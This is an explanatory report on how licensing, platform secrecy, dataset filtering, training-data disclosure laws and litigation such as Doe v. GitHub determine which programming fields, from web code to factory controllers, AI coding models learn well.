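# How platform incentives over public code shape where AI models are competent

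## How public code becomes skill in a model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to program mainly from public code, meaning source code that anyone can read online, whatever its licence permits. Web programming is abundant there and the programming of factory machines is scarce, largely for commercial reasons. Companies, platform owners and licence terms determine what appears in public. Most of those choices had nothing to do with AI, but they affect where a model is competent.

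A web developer and an engineer in a bottling plant might ask the same model for help. The developer wants a page that lets customers reset a password. Many public projects contain similar code, along with the bugs that other people found and the fixes they made. The engineer wants to change how a conveyor restarts after an emergency stop. No copy of the engineer's program has ever left the plant. It runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves.

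Fares (2026), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, gives several reasons why code like the engineer's stays private. The languages depend on the vendor. Robots made by ABB, for instance, have their own language, RAPID. Companies cannot share project data openly because their customers keep it private. Much of what defines a plant is recorded in wiring plans, timing schedules and functional diagrams rather than in program text. The programs themselves are also often drawn as diagrams. According to *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025), engineers prefer the graphical languages in IEC 61131-3, the international standard for controllers, whereas research on language models has moved towards the standard's text language, which looks more like C or Python.

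Kersting and Rummel (2025) report in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* that models can write code compatible with the standard without special preparation. But the models lack knowledge of particular function blocks (ready-made routines that a program calls) and of the code in related projects. That knowledge may be most of what matters when an engineer makes a change to a real conveyor.

A controller family of this sort is a closed platform, meaning a language, device or software system whose owner controls its tools and whose users mostly keep their code private. These tools, called the toolchain, are the compiler, simulator, libraries and test tools that anyone needs to run code on the platform.

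Five links connect a decision about publishing to a model's usefulness, and any of them can break:

1. Someone decides to publish code.
2. A model developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds models, collects it.
3. Training gives it a weight against everything else in the collection.
4. The model gains skill.
5. An evaluation measures that skill, or leaves it unmeasured.

### Publishing and collecting

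Most programming work stays out of public view. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing programming projects, held 630 million repositories (project folders) in 2025. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, 63% of these were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. A count of public projects therefore overstates how much working code a model developer can reach.

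Private code can still reach a model if its owner sells it to a model developer or a vendor builds its own model. Siemens has an assistant for industrial programming, but Fares notes that it is also closed, gives no access to the underlying model and integrates poorly with other vendors' software. Engineers who use Siemens controllers may therefore get help that those using a rival's do not.

Published code is not always collected, either. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes collections of code that come mainly from GitHub and from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The people who assemble these collections filter by signs of quality such as a repository's stars (users' bookmarks), the completeness of its documentation and the activity around it. Such a filter works well for a popular web framework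 but could easily exclude a sound library with a dozen users and no stars, written for an unusual controller.

Licences exclude more code. The Stack, an open collection of code for training, holds 3.1 terabytes in 30 programming languages and includes only permissively licensed code, which others may reuse under few conditions, usually that they keep the author's notice. Its successor, The Stack v2, holds 67.5 terabytes in 619 programming and markup languages. The first collection left out hundreds of languages whose code was already public, because its makers chose depth in popular languages over breadth.

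Leading laboratories also run their own crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or rank them for collection. Research on crawlers in general suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources.

### Weight in training

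The text and code that remain after collection and cleaning form the training corpus. The developer splits this corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable.

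The share of the corpus that a field occupies matters because training reduces an average error. Suppose that field *f* supplies a fraction *w* of the tokens, and that the model's average error on those tokens is *L*. The total error is then

total error = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … , with the fractions adding up to 1.

If one token in a million comes from factory control code, and the model's error on those tokens is about average, then halving that error reduces the total error by one part in two million. Because learning the specifics of such a field reduces the total so little, most of what the model learns about it has to come from features it shares with common fields, such as loops, conditions and arithmetic.

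Developers choose these fractions. After running experiments, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Coder family of coding models on a mixture of seven parts code, two parts text and one part mathematics. Ge and colleagues report that this mixture improved performance by more than 20% on average over training on code alone. A developer could also raise the share of a scarce programming language by repeating the existing code or generating more. Whether anyone does so for a given field depends on their priorities, and a field with few customers may not be worth the effort.

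Post-training then uses instructions, examples and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Data selection can be far stricter at this stage than in pre-training. CommitPack, a set of code changes paired with the programmers' descriptions of them, was filtered from 4 terabytes of raw data to 2 gigabytes, about one part in two thousand.

Published code plays a different part in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a form of post-training. The model attempts a task, a program such as a test suite scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires tasks, tests and a toolchain that can run many attempts without supervision, and popular open-source projects supply all three. SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents, contains about 2,400 tasks, each with tests and a working environment, drawn from real code changes in 11 open-source Python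 projects.

Such tasks need not come from published code. KodCode contains 447,000 synthetic exercises, each with a solution and tests. For a closed platform, the toolchain may therefore be scarcer than example programs. Kersting and Rummel's assistant checks its output by compiling it inside the chat window, and Rummel works for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes controllers. An outside laboratory would need the vendor's compiler to do the same, and a simulation of the machine to test what a program does. If the vendor will not license those tools, the laboratory loses this stage of training as well as the code.

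### From exposure to skill

Researchers usually measure coding skill by pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the code passes every test for the task, so passing three of four tests counts as a failure. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, evaluators often repeat each task and average the results. Suppose a model attempts three tasks in ten independent runs each, and succeeds ten times on the first task, five times on the second and never on the third. Its success rates are 100%, 50% and 0%, so its pass@1 is their mean, 50%.

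A low-resource language is a programming language with little public code compared with Python or Java. A no-resource language is one that a model has met almost nowhere in training. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, sorted nine languages into these classes and counted their public GitHub repositories in July 2025:

| Class | Public repositories |
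|---|---|
| High-resource | Python 21,500,000; Java 18,700,000 |
| Low-resource | R 981,000; Lua 517,000; Haskell 155,000; Julia 81,000; Racket 22,200 |
| No-resource | Gleam 2,900; MoonBit 400 |

The low-resource label covers a wide range, since R has over forty times as many repositories as Racket. The no-resource label depends on when a model's training data was collected. Gleam and MoonBit are new languages, and GitHub had 560 repositories for Gleam and 7 for MoonBit before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models in the study. A model with a later cutoff could have trained on more code in these languages, so the label may not apply to it.

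A model's skill in a programming language can be higher or lower than its exposure to that language would suggest. Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models that are now well behind the best and found that pass@1 on hard tasks fell from 59–89% in high-resource languages to 0–1% in no-resource ones. But another older model, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, could handle part of RAPID, a proprietary language for programming robots. In a case study that Fares reports, it edited RAPID programs using only instructions and examples in the prompt. It changed the arguments of movement commands with over 99% accuracy and added position offsets with about 92%. It was less accurate at reversing a whole movement routine, at 84% with English prompts and 77% with German ones.

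Llama probably succeeded because RAPID's structure resembles that of languages common in its training data. The tasks were also edits to existing programs, so the prompt already contained most of the vocabulary the model needed. The result is fair evidence that a model can do simple work in a language with scarce public code, but limited evidence about whether it can write a new program for a robot cell.

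Conversely, a model can train on plenty of code in a language and still write it badly if the language changes. MoonBit introduced a new way of organising packages in May 2025, which a model can't learn from code written before then. Models could have the same trouble with business software and hardware tools that have frequent releases.

### Whether anyone measures the skill

A coverage gap is a field that an evaluation does not test, even though people use the model there or the model could do harm there. Programming for closed platforms is likely to be one, because the secrecy that keeps these platforms' code out of training data also keeps it out of public tests.

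Giagnorio and colleagues knew of no public benchmark for a no-resource language, since such languages are usually proprietary, so they used Gleam and MoonBit as stand-ins and built the tests themselves. They translated 736 tasks into each language. They had ChatGPT draft the test suites, which they then had to repair heavily because ChatGPT did not know the languages. Gleam's creator reviewed a sample of 50 tasks. Both languages are open and have good documentation and helpful communities. Doing the same work for a vendor's controller dialect would require the vendor's cooperation.

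Even a test that covers a field can mislead. If its tasks, or near copies of them, were in the training corpus, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. Giagnorio and colleagues guarded against this in their additional training by searching the new data for any run of eight tokens that also occurred in a test task, then inspecting the matches by hand. This check is simple but requires the training data, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

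The chain raises the questions of whether scarce public code predicts weak skill and, if so, whether evaluations predictably miss the weak fields. If only the first is true, the problem is manageable, because a buyer or a safety team could see the weakness in test results. If both are true, it is harder to manage, because models would be most likely to fail in the fields with the least evidence, and a good overall score would not reveal the weakness.

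### Estimating exposure from outside

Answering the first question properly requires measuring exposure, the amount of a field's code that went into a particular model, but the leading laboratories do not publish their training corpora. Wan and colleagues find that training data is among the subjects companies are most opaque about. Their index covers the information a forecaster would want: the mix of domains in the data, third-party access, and enough detail to rebuild the collection. Average scores fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies between editions. IBM scored 95, so disclosure is at least possible.

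New laws have not filled the gap in public information about training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the scale as trillions of tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general and well short of detailing particular datasets. For Europe, OpenAI has published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also applies to later releases of that model.

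Orr, writing in October 2026, still judged the existing disclosures vague, and doubted that more detailed lists of contents would explain why developers included one source and left out another. Disclosing more can cost companies money in copyright suits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also says the California law would expose trade secrets, and is appealing against a court's refusal to block it.

A forecaster therefore works from proxies: how many public repositories a field has, what open collections such as The Stack contain, and whether a language existed before a model's training data ended. These proxies describe the code a model's developer could have collected, but not how much weight that code received in training.

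## Finding out why a field's code is public or private

The number of public repositories is the easiest of these proxies to obtain, but different counting methods give widely different results, and the number does not explain why code is scarce. A forecaster needs to know the reason, because a new language can gain thousands of public projects in two years, whereas a bank's trading system will probably never appear in public.

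### Counting repositories

Giagnorio and colleagues found about 21.5 million public Python repositories in July 2025. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a test of models on deliberately strange languages, gives 684,596 for May 2026. The second figure is much lower because it counts only repositories with a Python topic tag, a label that most owners don't add. If the ten months between the counts made little difference, about one public Python repository in 31 carries the tag.

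| Language | Repositories | Counting method | Python's count on the same method, divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 22,200 | All public repositories | 970 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | All public repositories | 7,400 |
| MoonBit | 400 | All public repositories | 54,000 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | Topic tags | 340 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | Topic tags | 62,000 |

Dividing the larger Python figure by the tag count for Brainfuck would give about 10,600 instead of 340, purely from mixing methods.

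Within one method, ratios are safer than totals because an undercount cancels out if it affects both languages equally. Suppose that a language has *N* repositories and that their owners tag a share *t* of them. The count is then *tN*, and for two languages

counted ratio = (*t*₁ / *t*₂) × (*N*₁ / *N*₂).

Sharma and Chopra assume that *t* is the same for every language. This is doubtful, because people who write in a hobby language may be more inclined to tag their repositories. If Brainfuck's users tag 10% of their repositories and Python's tag about 3%, the true ratio is a little over 1,000 rather than 340. The estimated ratio is then off by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 31 for the Python total.

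Ratios also depend on which repositories are counted. R has about 340 times as many public repositories as Gleam, but only about 64 times as many with roughly ten stars or more (18,000 against 280). R also has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, yet slightly fewer with that many stars. A ratio can therefore distinguish hundreds of repositories from tens of thousands, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on a twofold or threefold difference.

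Neither method measures quality, so an abandoned homework exercise counts as much as an operating system. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés et al., 2026) reports that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A field's count could therefore rise without people adding much new knowledge, and a count from late 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2025.

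Both methods also leave out private repositories, where most of the work on GitHub takes place. A proprietary language with millions of lines of code inside firms could have the same public count as MoonBit, which has little code anywhere, so a forecaster needs more than the count to tell them apart.

### Classifying the reason for scarcity

The following questions sort most fields:

1. Does much code exist anywhere? The date of the first stable release, job advertisements and the owner's customer numbers all help here. If little exists, the language is new or little used.
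2. Who wrote the missing code? If customers wrote it for their own use, it sits inside their firms.
3. May the people who hold the code publish it? The tool's licence and the usual contract with clients will show whether they can.
4. Would a competitor gain by reading it? If so, the owner probably treats it as a trade secret.
5. What does a buyer receive? Some products arrive only in compiled form, as machine instructions that people cannot easily read.

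A field's code is often private for several reasons. A useful check is to imagine removing each in turn and ask whether the code would then become public. For instance, if a controller vendor published its own function blocks, the programs inside bottling plants would still be private because the plants' owners hold them.

Public repositories for Gleam, a new language, increased fivefold in the sixteen months after its first stable version came out in March 2024. A forecaster should recount the repositories of such a language for each new model. Brainfuck dates from 1993 and is still rare because, like the other languages in EsoLang-Bench, it has almost no commercial value. A language's growth rate is therefore a better guide than its age to whether a recount is needed.

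COBOL, a business language from 1959, shows how much code customers can hold. LeadDev's *The programming languages facing an AI-driven existential crisis* (2025) cites a 2022 survey that found over 800 billion lines in daily use. Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools, commissioned the survey, so the figure may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of code. Making it public would take thousands of separate decisions by firms that have no particular reason to release it. Firms are more likely to start using their code privately to improve AI models. Ty Dunn, a co-founder of the coding assistant Continue, told LeadDev that companies with proprietary or niche languages collect examples in a central database to improve their own assistants. A model could become useful inside those companies while remaining weak for everyone else.

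In chip design, contracts often prevent sharing. A chip factory gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files describing what the factory can make, and usually requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Engineers cannot publish designs that reveal the kit's contents. A single rights holder can lift such a restriction for everyone, as happened in 2020 when Google and the American chip maker SkyWater published the kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. That technology was about two decades old, which suggests that the newest processes will be the last to open.

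Owners of trading software guard the code itself. In 2009 US prosecutors charged a departing Goldman Sachs programmer with stealing source code from the bank's high-frequency trading system. An appeals court threw out the federal conviction in 2012, but the case shows how far an owner may go to protect its code. The code is valuable because rivals lack it, so neither time nor more programmers will make it public. Owners are most likely to release code that no longer gives them an advantage.

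Owners can open the source of a compiled product piece by piece. For years, Nvidia released its Linux graphics drivers, the programs that let the operating system use its chips, only in compiled form. In 2022 it published the source of the part that runs inside the core of the operating system and kept the rest closed. When a library is closed, many people publish programs that use it, but almost nobody outside the owner publishes changes to the library itself. A model trained on that public code may be good at calling the library but poor at explaining why it crashes.

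### Why owners publish or withhold

Open-source software is code that its owner licenses for anyone to use, change and share. Someone has to pay for its development, and the economics of open source is largely about what they get in return. Building on work by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, Koren and colleagues list how public code benefits an individual or small team. It earns them a reputation that helps them get jobs, attracts consulting work from people who find the project through its documentation, and can advertise something they sell, such as a hosted version or extra features for large companies.

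Larger organisations have other reasons to publish code. When Apple made its Swift language open source in 2015, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that developers could then contribute to the language and help bring it to more platforms. Apple sells devices, which are worth more when more people can write programs for them. Software such as the Linux operating system is public mainly so that its maintenance can be shared. The pseudonymous blogger randogoth (2026) points out in *Free, Not Open* that the many parties that depend on Linux build it together. Public bodies can also save each other money by publishing code. Stevens (2026) explains in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* that a UK ministry published one of its systems in 2026 partly so that other departments could reuse the code instead of rebuilding it.

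These cases suggest that owners tend to publish code that makes their paid product more useful and to withhold code that a competitor could sell in its place. A closed platform can therefore have plenty of public sample programs and almost no public code for its internals.

Companies may restrict code they had given away when competitors find a way to sell it. According to randogoth, the software companies Elastic, MongoDB, Redis and HashiCorp all abandoned open-source licences after other firms turned their work into competing hosted services. Their main code stayed publicly readable online, but the new terms can keep it out of collections that filter by licence. Elastic and Redis have since added an open-source licence again, so the change can be reversed.

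Other reasons to withhold code have little to do with competition. Client confidentiality keeps much factory code private. US arms-export rules cover software for weapons, so a defence contractor cannot simply post missile-guidance code on GitHub. Security matters most where a reader could use the code to find a way to break into the system.

The bottling plant has almost none of the incentives to publish. Its owner sells drinks, so a well-regarded conveyor program brings in no customers. No other plant has the same machines in the same arrangement, so outsiders have little to contribute. Publishing would take some effort and might help an attacker. Web developers mostly have the opposite incentives, which is why the difference in public code between the two fields has lasted so long.

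### Whether AI reduces the reward for publishing

AI could weaken the incentive to publish code by coming between a project and its users. Koren and colleagues study this through vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an AI agent builds it, choosing open-source packages along the way. The person may never visit a package's website or learn its name, so the package's maintainer gains a user without the attention that used to lead to income or reputation.

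Their paper is a mathematical model of this trade. A developer pays to build a package, discovers how good it is, and releases it if the reward from users covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Let *v* be the share of use that goes through AI. If only direct users bring a reward, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level, and in the long run the number of released packages falls by the same proportion:

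released packages ÷ released packages before AI = 1 − *v*.

At *v* = 70%, only 30% of the packages remain. The paper's formulas and parameter values also imply that average quality falls by about 5%. The benefit to users falls by about 36%, even though AI has made each package easier to use.

AI also makes software cheaper to develop, but the saving is too small to compensate. At *v* = 70%, costs fall by about 12%. That would sustain the old rate of new development only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11%, but in the model it falls by 70%. To close the gap, AI-assisted users would have to bring in 84% as much as direct users do, or 84% of income would have to come from sources unaffected by how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts.

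If only professional developers use AI and the public still deals with projects directly, the prediction is instead that developers start more projects, the number released stays the same and average quality rises. The paper treats this case as the short run.

Some evidence fits the long-run story. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Tailwind also sells ready-made page components, which AI can now write, so lost visits may explain only part of the lost revenue. Koren and colleagues also cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow activity was already falling before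 then, and describes the model's result as a theoretical prediction. It recommends measuring whether people keep using and maintaining projects instead of only counting new ones.

The model's largest assumption is that rewards depend on direct users. This fits a small team that lives on consulting leads, but it fits Linux poorly because companies that depend on Linux pay people to work on it. The model also treats packages as alike except in quality. The paper acknowledges that some types could gain while others lose, so a forecaster cannot use the model to predict which fields would lose public code first.

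At least one developer has acted on a similar concern. In *Closing Up*, Saidi (2026) announced in October that OnboardingKit, a formerly open-source project, would continue as a closed product with free and paid licences. Saidi's reasons were that fewer people were reporting problems or offering changes, and that everything on GitHub became training data for models that would help others build the same thing. The old version remains public under its permissive licence but will get no updates. More of Saidi's 20-plus projects will follow.

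Public projects also face a new burden from people who send in AI-written changes and reports. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 widely used projects and found that after 2025 the number of pull requests rose while the share accepted fell. The file-transfer project curl ended its reward scheme for security reports in January 2026, after the share of valid reports dropped to about 5%. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) observes that maintainers are restricting what outsiders can send while leaving the code public. This is a much smaller loss of training data than closing the code would be, though fewer outsiders may add fixes and explanations.

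### Closing code for security

Security concerns have led to larger closures of public code in 2026 than worries about training data have. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its code in April after five years as an open-source business, according to OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026). Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, argues that anyone can now use an AI system to search public code systematically for weaknesses. The company still offers an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. But it has rewritten major parts of the commercial product, including how users log in and how it handles their data, so the public version no longer shows how the commercial one works.

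NHS England, which runs the English health service, made a similar decision on a larger scale. Its staff guidance required all repositories to be "private by default" from 11 May 2026 (Digital Health News, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). The decision followed vulnerability reports from a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) found that estimates of the closures in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 repositories to over 850. By late November, four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories, according to Näder's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026). Näder writes for a group that campaigns for free software, but the count comes from a public list of deleted repositories that others can check.

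The British government's digital advisers disagree with the policy. Their guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, appeared three days after the NHS deadline and tells departments to keep code open by default. It accepts that source code helps attackers and that AI may make it more useful to them, but calls the advantage "usually incremental" because attackers can already probe a running service or analyse compiled programs. It says the main danger comes from weaknesses that nobody fixes quickly. Closing previously public code may also achieve little. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology in the health service, argues in shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that AI developers have probably copied the code already.

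Kobie (2026) later reported, in the November article *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases*, that the security firm ControlPlane had found passwords or similar credentials, along with other vulnerabilities, in government code. This supports the worry that public code can expose a service. But the guidance says that credentials do not belong in any repository, public or private, so the finding also supports managing credentials better.

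These closures are few, and total activity is growing. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that contributions from developers in one economy to public repositories in another rose by 16% in one quarter. AI agents probably account for some of that rise, and more activity in existing projects does not mean that owners have become more willing to publish. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from public code.

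A forecaster should therefore look for closures field by field, especially where a few organisations supply most of the public code. The withdrawn NHS repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, health statistics and the standards by which medical systems exchange data. Copies survive, and a model trained before May could well have learned from the originals. But later versions won't be public, so future models could give confident advice based on outdated standards and services. The closures may also last because, according to the government guidance, private code drifts away from what was once public, and the work needed to publish it safely grows the longer it stays closed.

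## Estimating what code reached the training data

Model developers discard much of the public code they could use, and some now buy code that was never public. An estimate of training data based on a count of public repositories therefore has to subtract the code a developer filtered out and add the code it obtained privately. The amount filtered out is easier to estimate, because The Stack, an open collection of training code, reports how much its filters removed.

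### Licence filters

For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories and found no licence in 82% of them. They excluded this code because its owners had not explicitly permitted reuse, even though anyone can read it. They also excluded code under copyleft licences, which require distributed derived works to carry the same licence. Advocates of copyleft had argued that AI models and their output could violate those terms.

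The Stack excluded far more code for lacking a licence than for being copyleft. The copyleft licences among the 20 most common results account for about 2.6% of repositories, and some repositories may be counted more than once because the list includes several names for the same licence. But excluding a small share of repositories could still remove a lot of the code in one field. The official version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is copyleft and has tens of millions of lines in a single repository.

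The figures for each language combine copyleft code with unlicensed code, so they can't show which fields a copyleft filter alone would thin most. They do show that the licence filter as a whole was very uneven:

| Language | Public files (millions) | Left after the licence filter | Left after removing near-duplicates too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 23.3 | 52% | 26% |
| Rust | 6.3 | 49% | 27% |
| Haskell | 2.1 | 45% | 31% |
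| Python | 106.9 | 22% | 14% |
| Lua | 5.2 | 16% | 11% |
| Java | 279.2 | 15% | 9% |
| Visual Basic | 2.0 | 10% | 6% |

Rust had about three times as many public files as Visual Basic before filtering and about fourteen times as many after. One possible reason is that much Rust code is libraries meant for reuse, whose authors take care to add a licence, whereas people who write office macros or class exercises have no need to. Java lost a larger share of its files than Haskell did, even though Java is more popular. Licensing doesn't explain all of these losses, because the same step also dropped empty files, unreadable files and files over one megabyte.

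*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the rule that had removed the most code, keeping unlicensed files as well as permissively licensed ones. It still excluded code under commercial licences. It also excluded copyleft code, because the copyleft community's views on training were unclear and there was relatively little of this code. In the training data for the largest StarCoder 2 model, Rust had under three times as many files as Visual Basic, close to the original ratio.

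File counts for some languages changed far more between the two collections than a licence rule would suggest. After deduplication, R went from about 40,000 files to over 5 million, and Swift from none to over 7 million. Copyleft can't be the reason, since both collections exclude it. The first collection identified languages by file extension and the second used a classifier, which may account for part of the jump. A forecaster who finds a language missing from an open collection should therefore check GitHub directly before concluding that models weren't trained on it. Coverage also varies by release. Lozhkov and colleagues describe a later version of The Stack with 384 languages, many times the original number.

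No newer open collection appears to have replaced these two. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a November 2025 survey of coding models, still calls The Stack v2 the industry standard.

For a field that these figures don't cover, a forecaster can draw a random sample of its public repositories and sort them by licence. Suppose that of 100 repositories, 20 have a permissive licence, 15 have a copyleft licence and 65 have none. The share that survives is then

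- 20% if the developer accepts only permissive licences, as The Stack's makers did;
- 85% if it also accepts unlicensed code, as in The Stack v2;
- 100% if it takes everything public.

With a sample of 100, the first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the developer's policy affects the estimate much more than sampling error does.

Commercial developers have a reason to train on all public code, whatever its licence. Kocetkov and colleagues found that small models trained on permissively licensed Python could match some earlier published results, but models trained on Python under all licences did much better. OpenAI trained the original Codex, an early coding model, on Python files from 54 million public repositories and did not disclose how it handled licences. For a leading commercial model, a reasonable first guess is therefore that 100% of a field's public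 code reached the training data. If the forecast would change were the share only 20%, the forecaster should treat the field's exposure as uncertain.

### Filters for repetition, size and origin

Most files on GitHub are copies. Of the 51.8 billion files in the repositories that Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded, only about a tenth were unique. The researchers then looked for near-duplicates among the permissively licensed files by comparing the words in them. If *A* and *B* are the sets of distinct words in two files, then

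similarity = (number of words in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (number of words in *A* or *B* or both).

They treated two files as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.85. For example, two files that have 100 distinct words each and share 92 of them have a similarity of 92 ÷ 108, or just over 0.85, so one would be removed.

Removing near-duplicates cut 38.6% of the permissively licensed files, and the models trained on the remaining files performed better in every experiment. A field that loses many near-duplicates therefore loses a smaller share of its useful material than of its files. Industrial code could be an exception, because the programs for two similar machines may differ only in a few names and settings, and the filter can't distinguish a careful adaptation from a mere copy.

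Other rules suit web code better than industrial code. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines, files marked as program-generated and, in nearly all languages, files with less than a quarter letters by character count. In fields where tools write most of the text, such rules could remove much of what people publish, such as the circuit descriptions that chip-design software produces. Kocetkov and colleagues discarded binary files, which are not stored as text. If a controller vendor's software saves projects in a binary format, an engineer could publish a whole plant's programs without adding anything to such a collection.

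Size limits can reduce a language's volume far more than its file count. In The Stack, the licence step kept about an eighth of the files in SQL, the main database language, but only about 1% of their volume. The largest files were probably data copied out of databases, so a model trained without them would have missed little about how to write SQL.

Filters can also help a scarce field by shrinking the common ones. Between deduplication and the final training data for Lozhkov and colleagues' largest model, HTML fell from 2,420 gigabytes to 99. JavaScript fell from 1,115 to 200 and Java from 548 to 200, which suggests that the researchers capped both. Haskell lost about a fifth of its volume, but its share of the data for the 32 listed languages rose from 0.08% to 0.22%, so its weight *w* in the formula for total training error nearly tripled.

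Owners can ask the makers of both collections to remove their code, but these requests have a limited effect. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper about a model trained on part of The Stack, points out that a request covers only individual repositories. Other people may have copied the code elsewhere, as its licence allowed, and those copies are hard to find. Deleting a project from GitHub may not keep it out of later collections either, because The Stack v2 draws on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that aims to preserve all published source code.

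### What *Doe v. GitHub* decided

A developer's choice of filter depends partly on legal risk. In 2022 anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, GitHub and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, over Codex and Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub and OpenAI developed together. They alleged that Copilot was trained on all available public repositories on GitHub and sometimes reproduced the open-source code they had published there almost word for word, without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms.

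The plaintiffs did not claim that this output infringed their copyright, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case. They relied instead on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the copyright notice, without authority.

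The case mattered for more than copyleft code, because permissive licences usually require attribution too. If the programmers had won, a developer that had trained only on permissively licensed code could still have faced claims.

On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of this claim. Judge Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that, according to the programmers' own allegations, Copilot created new works that had never contained the information. For the claim to succeed, someone must have removed a notice from a copy of an existing work, and nobody had. The court did accept that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

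The ruling leaves several questions open:

- **Whether developers broke section 1202(b) at the training stage.** The court declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given enough notice that they wished to pursue it.
- **Whether training on code infringes copyright.** This claim was not before the court.
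- **Whether the companies broke the licences as contracts.** The appeal concerned only part of the lawsuit, and the complaint also includes two claims for breach of contract.

The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the AI training at issue was lawful, so the headline of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), which says the court "saves AI Training", overstates the ruling. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and filed a brief on the winning side. The article itself is more careful, saying that the decision is no blanket defence for AI-generated code and that a close resemblance between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

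The ruling makes it slightly more likely that developers will keep collecting public code whatever its licence, though a cautious developer might keep its filters until courts have settled the contract and copyright questions. The ruling is not evidence of what code existing models were trained on, since developers chose that data before the court decided.

### What hosting sites allow

Hosting sites hold both public and private code, so their own rules also affect which code is used for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that the company does not train AI models on "private repository content at rest", meaning the files stored there. But since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained models on data from individuals' interactions with Copilot unless they opt out, and that data can include interactions in private repositories.

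The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the interaction data includes prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, repository structure and user feedback. GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and excludes the business and enterprise plans.

Code from a private project can therefore reach training in fragments, most likely when somebody uses a personal plan for work. To prevent this, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using personal plans with the university's code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval. An employer without such a rule may be supplying training data without knowing it.

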